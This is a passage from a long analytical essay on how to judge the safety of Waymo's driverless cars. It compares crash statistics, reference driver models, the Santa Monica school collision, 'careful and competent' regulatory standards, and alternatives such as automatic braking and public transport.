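In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, the researchers removed Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than raising the human rate.

They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company, and merged duplicates to get 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that were off public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's fame. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human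 driver.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

Judging crashes from short descriptions is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against the federal records. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes reached the police. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Police may attend a crash without filing a report, so this doesn't prove an undercount. If Waymo's driverless count were too low by the same proportion, the reduction would be about 64% instead of 68%.

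| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own count had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers.

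San Francisco is harder to dismiss, because 25 crashes are enough to take seriously.

### Why the two sources differ

The headline figures, 82% and 68%, differ mostly because they cover different outcomes. Waymo's 82% is for crashes with injuries, while the institute's 68% also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%. This is close to Waymo's figure partly by luck, since the institute's injury rates for driverless cars and human drivers are both well below Waymo's, by about the same factor. Its researchers didn't adjust the human rate upward, and they left out Waymo crashes in which someone complained of pain but left the scene.

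The disagreement about San Francisco comes from the injury rates used for human drivers. Waymo corrects its human rates for under-reporting and the institute does not, so removing Waymo's correction makes the two sets easier to compare. They still cover different years and areas with different boundaries, and the institute's rates include all types of vehicle, while Waymo's include only passenger vehicles.

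| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo, as published | Waymo, without the correction | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two sources' estimates of how often human drivers have injury crashes are close for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco, Waymo's estimate is more than three and a half times the institute's. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo's cars drove almost entirely within the city during the study. Waymo used county records and weighted them towards the streets where its cars drive.

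Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as a reasonable comparison that needs fewer assumptions. But without Waymo, somebody would still be driving its passengers around central San Francisco, which favours Waymo's approach in principle. San Francisco is also where the company's result depends most on its own modelling, so an independent check of the adjustment would be most useful there.

Police records add to the problem. Waymo warns in its release notes that California's police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The institute's figures are consistent with this. In its San Francisco crash data, 53% of human-driven vehicles were in crashes with an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting explains some of the difference, but Texas has the same threshold as California, and the share in Austin was 41%. If minor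 human crashes are missing from the San Francisco data while the researchers kept Waymo's, Waymo will look worse than it should. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's San Francisco rate was 76% below that of human drivers by the institute's own figures, though Waymo had only five such crashes. Streetsblog SF (2026), which is not a pro-car publication, also suggested that the 35% might reflect inconsistent police reporting.

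### How much each choice moves the result

Waymo's published rates are enough to show what happens if an analyst changes one choice and leaves the rest alone.

| Choice | Human rate | Waymo's rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, as published | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Crashes counted instead of crashed vehicles | 2.09 | 0.67 | 68% |
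| Both of these changes | 1.42 | 0.67 | 53% |
| San Francisco, as published | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| San Francisco, with Phoenix's human rate | 1.95 | 0.67 | 66% |

Counting crashes instead of vehicles is a mistake. (The table assumes that injury crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, as police-reported crashes do overall.) Using Phoenix's drivers to judge San Francisco's taxis is also a mistake, and an analyst who used a single national or regional average would make a milder version of it. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Using the rate for Phoenix's human drivers in San Francisco would lower the reduction for all cities combined from 82% to 71%.

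Some correction for unreported crashes is needed because Waymo counts every alleged injury and the police don't, but the size of the correction is a judgement. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and under-reporting may be higher or lower in these five cities. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a confidence interval for the estimate, so its published intervals leave this uncertainty out. Dropping the correction lowers Waymo's estimated safety advantage by eight percentage points, more than the three or so that chance could account for.

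The airbag comparison is less sensitive to these choices. Waymo's estimate of an 82% reduction in airbag deployments includes no correction for unreported crashes. Replacing San Francisco's human airbag rate with Phoenix's lowers the city's estimated reduction from 84% to 76%, a much smaller drop than for injuries. The airbag figures are therefore a good starting point for someone who distrusts Waymo's adjustments.

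Counting airbag deployments also helps answer the objection that driverless taxis injure fewer people partly because they often travel empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved empty cars. Jang found that 28% of more serious driverless crashes from several companies injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

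Whether empty cars should count depends on the question. Including them biases a test of how well the AI drives. But if a city wants to know how many people will get hurt, having no one in the car is a real advantage, at least until empty taxis start adding to the traffic.

### Deaths, snow and other companies

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough to compare one with the human rate. In the institute's data, about 22 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes for every billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes. The institute found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars, but a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

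At the human rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. To rule out that rate with the usual 95% confidence, a fleet could have no more than one vehicle in a fatal crash over the same distance. A fleet whose true rate was half the human rate would have a count that low only about one time in five.

The RAVE checklist warns against using injury figures to estimate the missing death rate. Fatal crashes have their own mix of causes, so an 82% reduction in injuries doesn't imply an 82% reduction in deaths. Waymo points to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are grounds for optimism, but simulations can't establish the death rate on real roads.

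The cities in Waymo's data get little snow, so neither the Waymo figures nor the human ones include much driving in snow, and the 82% may not hold in a city with hard winters. The data also don't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. In the institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving late at night than human drivers do, the human rate is too low for a fair comparison, because people crash more often at night, and Waymo's advantage is larger than it seems.

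No comparable crash rate exists for other companies, because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate one. Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the institute's data, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that is a high or low rate. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require operators to report mileage by month and location, and they warn against applying Waymo's results to other companies.

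Jang examined what kinds of crashes driverless cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. When two human drivers have a rear-end crash, one car hits the other, so the ratio of cars that hit to cars that are hit is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.12, meaning they hit another car about once for every eight times they were hit. Excluding the company that dominates the data, the ratio was 0.14, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

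Such a ratio doesn't measure how often a fleet crashes. Bad driving could even lower it, if a fleet's sudden braking caused other drivers to run into its cars. That seems unlikely for Waymo, because Teoh and colleagues estimate that its cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. However, the estimate has a wide margin of error, which just includes no difference.

### Which human drivers?

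Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It says it does this to answer the research question "what is the effect of Waymo's driving on the status quo." Researchers judged automatic emergency braking the same way, by its effect on the drivers actually on the road. This baseline is also more practical, because calculating a crash rate for sober drivers would require knowing how many miles sober people drive, which nobody records.

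The critics answer that this sets the standard too low. Streetsblog SF reported the institute's results under a headline that called the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues write, more mildly, that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe". They consider it equally legitimate to compare the cars with how people drive now and with how well a person could drive. Waymo's researchers don't really disagree. In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues treat beating the status quo as something the public already expects of the technology, and discuss benchmarks based on sober, attentive drivers.

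The critics are right about what standard a regulator might set. But they haven't shown that all local drivers are the wrong baseline for estimating how road injuries would change if Waymo's cars replaced a cross-section of those drivers.

But Waymo's cars may not be replacing a cross-section of human drivers. Waymo compares its service to human ride-hailing, and many of its passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber or a taxi, so the status quo for those trips is a professional driver. (Some would have taken a bus, but that comparison belongs under the best feasible alternative.) Professional drivers may crash less than average because they practise all day, or more because they are tired and watching an app. Waymo says that no public source gives both their miles and their crashes across a wide range of outcomes.

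Cruise tried to fill this gap by comparing its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hailing in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* criticizes the human figure because the researchers who produced it had a rate they were highly confident in for a small part of the city, but used a higher one for the whole city.

We have no measured rate for sober or professional drivers, but to match Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, they would need to have less than a fifth as many as the average local driver, or about a quarter as many without the correction for unreported crashes.

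## Specifying the ideal human: the attentive driver and the careful driver

There is no measured crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, so anyone comparing a driverless car with such a driver has to model the driver. A reference driver model is a computer model of how a specified kind of human driver would respond in a traffic conflict. The tester puts the model and the car's software into the same simulated conflict, such as a van pulling out of a side street, and compares the results.

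The hard part is deciding which human failings the ideal driver keeps. Real drivers drink, look at their phones, speed, misjudge gaps, swerve the wrong way and need time to react. If the modeller removes all of these failings, including the reaction time, the model no longer describes a person. But an ideal driver who is only sober and off the phone may still speed past schools. A machine can share any failing left in the model and still pass the test.

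*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) distinguishes a careful driver, who perceives risk in time, from a competent driver, who has the skill to deal with it. Attentiveness is a third quality, since a driver can watch the road closely and still drive too fast for it.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's best-known model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo (2022) introduced it as "an ideal human state for driving". The modelled driver is never drunk and never looks away, but still needs time to react.

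Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain how the model sets that response time in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. Some surprises are abrupt, like a cyclist shooting out of an alley, and others build slowly, like a car drifting across a lane line. The modellers mark when the surprising event starts and ends, and call the interval the ramp-up time. They fit a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road, so that response time equals a fixed amount (the intercept) plus a multiple of the ramp-up time. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for the intercept and 1 for the multiple, the driver would respond in 0.7 seconds to an event that took 0.2 seconds to develop, and in 2.5 seconds to one that took 2 seconds.

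Changing the intercept is roughly like choosing a faster or slower part of the human population. Waymo uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so it compares its cars with a quicker ideal driver when the people at risk have no protection.

The modelled driver acts once the response time has passed. The tester simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever has the best outcome. A person would have to choose without knowing the outcomes. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody drives as well as the model, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes.

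Before Waymo launches a driverless service, its software must have no more collisions, and no more events likely to cause serious injury, than NIEON. This must hold within each group of similar conflicts, for vehicles as a whole, and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, so that good results with cars can't offset bad results with cyclists. An event counts as serious when the estimated chance of a serious injury reaches 10% for most pedestrians, or 1.5% for children.

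NIEON models only how a driver responds once a conflict has begun. It starts with the speed and position of the car under test, including any effects of that car's earlier driving choices. This is a sensible way to isolate reflexes. But if the car drives past a school at 40 mph, so does its reference driver. The car can then pass the test by braking slightly sooner than NIEON, even if both would hit a child.

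NIEON is therefore a demanding standard when nobody could have foreseen the conflict, but a lenient one when a sensible driver would have expected it. This weakness extends beyond Waymo. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticizes simulated tests in general for concentrating on avoiding collisions and lacking a comprehensive way to judge the rest of the driving.

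### Sixteen fatal crashes

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. The study simulated the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. This driver entered a conflict in 16 of the simulations.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
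|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 16 conflicts. Allowing for chance alone, the true share of collisions avoided in such conflicts could be from about 48% to 93% for Waymo and from about 35% to 85% for NIEON.

The case-by-case results are more informative than the count. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's software had the lower injury risk in every event, which must include ties where both avoided the crash. So Waymo avoided all ten collisions that NIEON avoided, and the difference in the count comes from two conflicts. If the two drivers were equally good, Waymo would be the one to avoid the crash in both of those one time in four. But Waymo also had a lower injury risk in all six conflicts where NIEON crashed, which would happen by luck only one time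 in 64. This is fair evidence that the software takes better evasive action than the model in crashes like these, but poor evidence of how much better.

The crashes also come from one city, and Waymo's own researchers ran the simulations. Kusano and colleagues were already citing the 84% figure for NIEON in 2022, so the results probably come from fairly old software. Because every case began with another road user's mistake, the comparison doesn't measure crashes the software itself would cause.

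### The Reference Driver

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON, the Reference Driver or ReD, developed from research with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD models the whole process. Its simulated driver holds beliefs about what other road users will do, updates them as the situation changes, and picks a manoeuvre (braking, swerving or both) while still unsure. ReD runs without people marking up each scenario by hand, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of them.

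Waymo calls ReD a "careful and competent" driver and says it can anticipate risks and avoid entering conflicts. That would fix NIEON's main weakness. But the same announcement lists "adaptive driver behavior" as a possible extension of the model, and slowing down near a school before any child is in sight sounds like adaptive behaviour. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the research behind ReD, tested the model on conflicts between vehicles, none involving pedestrians. Four of its authors worked for Waymo, which also paid the university for part of the research. The code is open to academics, so researchers outside Waymo can check how early the modelled driver slows down.

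### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove away with nobody inside. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth and ran between it and the large SUV ahead, into the path of the Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

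In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called this difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its technology. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

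Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, replied in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He took Waymo's model to be something like NIEON, and objected that it ignores how cautious a driver should have been before the girl came into view. A child appearing between vehicles outside a school at drop-off time is an ordinary event, and a careful driver would already have allowed for it. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he added that such a driver might have taken another route, and that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

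Waymo and Koopman describe different ideal drivers, so both can be right about their own. Waymo's driver reacts like an attentive person but is travelling at the speed Waymo's car had chosen, while Koopman's driver has already chosen a lower speed.

Suppose the attentive human takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If this driver slows only from 17 to 14 mph before reaching the girl, she must have appeared roughly 8.9 metres ahead. To show how much approach speed matters, the table changes only that speed and keeps the distance, reaction time and braking the same.

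| Approach speed | Distance covered before braking | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 7.6 m | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 7.2 m | 11 mph |
| 15 mph | 6.7 m | 8 mph |
| 14 mph | 6.3 m | 3 mph |
| 13 mph | 5.8 m | stops 0.7 m short |

An attentive human driver approaching at about 14.5 mph would have done as well as Waymo's car did from 17 mph, and one approaching at 13 mph would not have hit her. On the same assumptions, Waymo's car reacted about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human would have, and it would have stopped in time from 16 mph. Other plausible reaction times and braking rates change these speeds by about 1 mph. The calculation ignores the fact that a slower car would also have been further back when she ran out, so it is not a reconstruction. But it suggests that driving slightly slower, which would add about four seconds to every 100 metres, could have mattered more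 than the difference in reaction time.

Waymo's figure therefore supports only the claim that its car braked better than an attentive person would have from the same speed. It doesn't show that the car was driving well when the girl appeared. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school, so its software almost certainly had the school's location.

Koopman's careful driver has a weakness too, because Koopman doesn't say how fast this driver goes. After a crash, a critic can always pick a speed at which the car would have stopped in time, and hindsight makes that speed look obvious. Anyone who uses the careful driver as a baseline has to set the driver's speed beforehand, such as the speed for passing a queue of cars outside a school, and accept that standard even when a child gets hurt.

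The posted speed limit doesn't settle the matter. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably above 15 mph moments earlier, in the slower zone. That's possible, but a car can gain 2 mph in a few metres, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the car's speed in the 15 mph zone.

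Others defended the car by comparing it with actual drivers. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, a University of San Francisco researcher named Riggs said that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. This comparison uses the status quo baseline, which may well favour Waymo. It doesn't answer Koopman's argument, because Koopman never claimed that most drivers are careful.

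NHTSA, the federal regulator, has taken up Koopman's question in an investigation it opened five days after the collision. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the children present. It also asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, but the public copy of the company's reply leaves out the answers.

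The NTSB had not published a probable cause as of September 2026, and NHTSA's case appears to remain open. A separate NHTSA inquiry concerns how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles.

### "Careful and competent" in British law

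The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 put an ideal driver into British law. It requires the government to publish safety principles and consider them when deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may use the roads. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on a draft of those principles, sets out the Act's two aims: authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should be safer with these vehicles than they would otherwise be.

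The first aim uses an idealized human as the baseline, and the second uses the world without the vehicles. A vehicle can meet only one of these aims. If it drives better than the average person but worse than a careful one, it could make the roads safer without meeting the first aim. If it drives as well as a careful person but mostly carries people who would have taken the train, it could meet the first aim and still increase the number of crashes.

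The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advised on the Act, had considered three possible standards. A vehicle might have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

These three standards would treat the Santa Monica collision differently. Under the first, the result depends on whether a careful driver would have slowed down. Under the second, it depends on who was to blame. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that the girl had entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, so a driver who hit her at a legal speed might not have been at fault. A single collision is almost no evidence under the third, which concerns a whole fleet's record.

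Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions left the choice to ministers. In its draft of 17 June 2026, the department proposes the careful and competent driver as the minimum, though the Act would allow a higher standard.

Some of the 80 people and organizations that answered an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than the careful driver. According to the Department for Transport's summary, they argued that the standard isn't high even for people, that machines have better senses and don't get distracted, and that the public won't accept vehicles that are only as good as a careful driver. Some also thought the standard implied that the government accepts the present number of road deaths, but they were confusing careful drivers with all present drivers.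 Present deaths include those caused by drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, so a fleet that matched careful drivers should kill fewer people than the drivers it replaced.

Respondents who opposed a higher bar gave mostly practical reasons. They said it would lengthen checks, raise costs, delay the vehicles' benefits and go beyond the international rules. One feared that very cautious vehicles would provoke other drivers into aggression. The department was most persuaded by the difficulty of defining "higher than careful and competent", since many of the behaviours respondents listed under it were also what they expected of a careful driver.

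That difficulty also counts against the lower standard, because nobody gave the department a clear definition of careful and competent driving. The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected the idea because early fleets will be too small to prove they meet one. Instead, the draft describes behaviour in ten principles. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That doesn't quite follow, because software can behave carefully in every test and still make mistakes that people don't make.

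Under principle 10, companies that compare their vehicles with people should use data representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". That description doesn't exclude drivers who fail to anticipate hazards. A driver like NIEON would fit it if the car whose speed it inherited was obeying the rules, and the department itself remarks that one operator's "ideal human driver" may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions". But principle 3 requires vehicles to predict hazards and respond to them proactively. A car that beat NIEON outside the school in Santa Monica could therefore satisfy the comparison in principle 10 and still fail principle 3.

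The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the final wording may differ from the draft.

### The same words in UN rules

A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same phrase, calling for safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". In June the department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if adopted. An existing UN rule on automated lane-keeping supplies two computer models of such a driver, which testers can use to decide whether a person could have prevented a crash.

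In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) checked both models against 38 near-crashes that cameras and radar recorded on American roads. In each, a slower car cut in front of a driver, who avoided it by braking. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the reconstruction and let each model respond instead.

The first model starts reacting to a cut-in once the other car has moved more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane. After 1.15 seconds it brakes hard, but only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. It generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed three times. The second model brakes in proportion to the danger. It generally started braking much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements. A vehicle could easily do better than the first model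 of a "competent and careful" driver but worse than the second.

The test slightly favours the real drivers because the researchers studied only events in which the driver avoided a crash. This can't explain much of the difference, since only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The drivers were volunteers who weren't chosen for their skill, though the researchers excluded events in which distraction played a part. So the first model, which is supposed to represent a careful driver, did worse than ordinary people who were paying attention.

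Even the reaction time is open to dispute. One of the British respondents suggested that automated vehicles should react in under 1.6 seconds, which the respondent described as the response time that courts consider reasonable. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react travels 12 metres further before braking than one who takes 1.15.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Since this definition describes real people, researchers could recruit some, send them past a school at drop-off time and record their speeds. The recordings would set a speed for Koopman's careful driver before the next collision happens, and Waymo could start its model from that speed instead of its own car's.

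## Finding the best feasible alternative

A city that wants fewer people hurt on its roads has options besides driverless cars and its current drivers. It could run more buses, slow traffic, or wait for people to buy cars with better brakes. Some of these options might prevent more injuries than driverless cars would. Others are little more than proposals without funding.

### Five tests for a rival

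To find the best feasible alternative, start by listing the options. The list should include carrying on as before, arrangements in which people and an AI share the work, and whatever the AI's opponents say they would do instead. Then ask the same questions about each:

- **Cost:** How much would it cost each year, and whose budget would pay?
- **Staff:** Are there enough trained people, and would they take the job?
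- **Legal authority:** Can the body making the choice do this, or would somebody else have to change the law?
- **Political support:** Who would have to approve it, and have they ever approved anything similar?
- **Date of arrival:** When would it start working, and how many people would it reach?

The best feasible alternative is the option that would work best among those that pass the feasibility tests. An option that fails them is an ideal, even if it sounds practical. The AI has to pass the same tests, since a system that no regulator has licensed isn't available yet.

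The best alternative can depend on how soon each option is available. In the benefits office, officials make 1,000 errors a year, the AI would make 600, and officials with second readers would make 500. Suppose the office needs two years to recruit the second readers. Over five years, it would make 3,500 errors if it waited for them and 3,000 if it used the AI throughout. Waiting would lead to fewer errors only if the second readers could start in less than a year. Using the AI for two years and then switching to second readers would reduce the total to 2,700, provided the office kept recruiting in the meantime.

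The answers also depend on who is choosing. A city council can build a bus lane but can't rewrite national standards for car brakes, so it should treat better brakes as something that will or won't happen whatever it decides.

Political support is the easiest test to abuse, because the people applying it may be the reason an option fails. A minister who refuses to fund second readers can't then cite the lack of funds as an argument for the AI, because the minister could change that decision. An outside analyst predicting what the office will do, however, has to accept the refusal as a fact.

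### How far each measure reaches

The number of injuries a road-safety measure prevents depends on how well it works and how much driving it affects. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they do very little of the driving. According to IIHS, they covered about 50 million miles during the insurers' study, while people in the same areas drove about 222 billion, more than 4,400 times as many.

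Waymo's fleet has grown quickly since then. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts its total mileage at 170.7 million by the end of 2025, and six months later it had reached 271.3 million. At that pace, Waymo's annual mileage is about 0.3% of what people drove in a year in the areas the insurers studied. Preventing 82% of injury crashes on 0.3% of the miles would lower the total number of injury crashes by about 0.25%.

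Automatic emergency braking does less for each car but is installed in far more cars. MITRE (2025), reporting on a partnership between the US government and carmakers, found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49% overall, with a reduction of 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. The version that detects people reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a car by only 9%.

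Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking to at least 95% of their new light vehicles. They have now done so, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The required standard was low, since a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single low-speed test, though many current systems do much better.

A stricter standard has taken longer. Congress ordered one in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) gives the agency's estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year, about 1% of American road deaths. The carmakers' trade group sued. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 because current systems still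 struggle at high speed and in low light (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes safety campaigners who found the delay "particularly confounding" when the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars. An analyst should treat basic automatic braking separately from braking that meets the strict standard. Basic braking will spread as people replace their old cars, so it belongs in forecasts both with and without driverless taxis. The strict standard is still a policy choice, and it may not take effect until ten years after Congress ordered it.

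Other kinds of driver assistance may not help at all. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation, which the driver has to supervise, prevents crashes. The institute's president described it as a convenience feature, like power windows.

### Driverless cars against the newest ordinary cars

If the alternative to driverless cars is better ordinary cars, the fairest comparison is with the newest ones. Waymo made this comparison with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) covered 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and used liability claims as a stand-in for crashes in which the insured driver was at fault.

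| Waymo compared with | Property-damage claims | Bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of the newest cars, with modern driver assistance | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

The table also implies how much safer the newest cars are than the average car. Over a distance in which average drivers have 100 injury claims, Waymo would have 8. That is a tenth of what drivers of the newest cars would have, so those drivers would have about 80. Giving every driver a recent car would therefore remove about a fifth of injury claims (11% to 29%, allowing for rounding). This may overstate the benefit, because people who buy new cars may drive more carefully.

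Waymo helped run the study, and the result depends on how accurately the researchers estimated the distance people drove. But even if people had driven twice as far as estimated, Waymo would still have had 80% fewer injury claims than drivers of the newest cars.

### Buses, speed limiters and safer streets

Critics of driverless cars mention public transport more than any other alternative. How much safer it is than driving depends on whose deaths an analyst counts. Scientific American's *These Charts Explain Why Public Transit Is Safer Than Driving* reports an estimate by the transport researcher Todd Litman that public transport's rate of death or injury is about one tenth that of car travel. Figures for 2015 from the National Academies show a smaller gap, with 0.45 deaths per 100 million passenger miles on public transport and 0.78 on highways. The likely reason is that Litman's figure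 covers only passengers, while the 2015 figures seem to cover everyone killed, including pedestrians hit by buses.

*Hidden Traffic Safety Solution*, from APTA, the American transit industry's association, finds that cities where residents average more than 50 transit trips a year have about half the traffic death rate of cities where they average fewer than 20. But cities with good transit also tend to be compact and walkable, which makes them safer anyway, so a sprawling city shouldn't expect to halve its road deaths by buying buses.

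American transit ridership also fell, from 10.6 billion trips in 2014 to 7.7 billion in 2024, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Mass Transit*. APTA's *Public Transportation Ridership Report* (2026) estimates that trips in the second quarter of 2026 were 3.49% higher than a year earlier. If ridership keeps growing at that rate, it will return to its 2014 peak in about 2032.

Money is the main obstacle. As federal pandemic aid runs out, some agencies are close to what the UC Institute of Transportation Studies' *Transit Finance at a Precipice* (2026) calls a "fiscal cliff". The Eno Center for Transportation's *Mass Transit Agency Fiscal Woes* recounts how Illinois and New York raised taxes to rescue their largest systems. Those taxes show that political support can exist, but New York spent the money on preventing severe cuts, not on new lines. More buses are a feasible alternative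 in a city whose voters have just agreed to pay for them, but in many other cities it is uncertain whether the existing buses will keep running.

The remaining measures mostly work by slowing drivers down or keeping drunk people from driving. Speed limiters prevent a car from exceeding the legal limit or make doing so harder. Scientific American reports that American trials are under way but gives no figure for crashes prevented. It also reports that at least 19 states allow speed cameras and that New York City has lowered speed limits in some areas, particularly near schools. Early data suggest that the city's congestion charge has reduced crashes and injuries, though a charge also reduces the number of cars.

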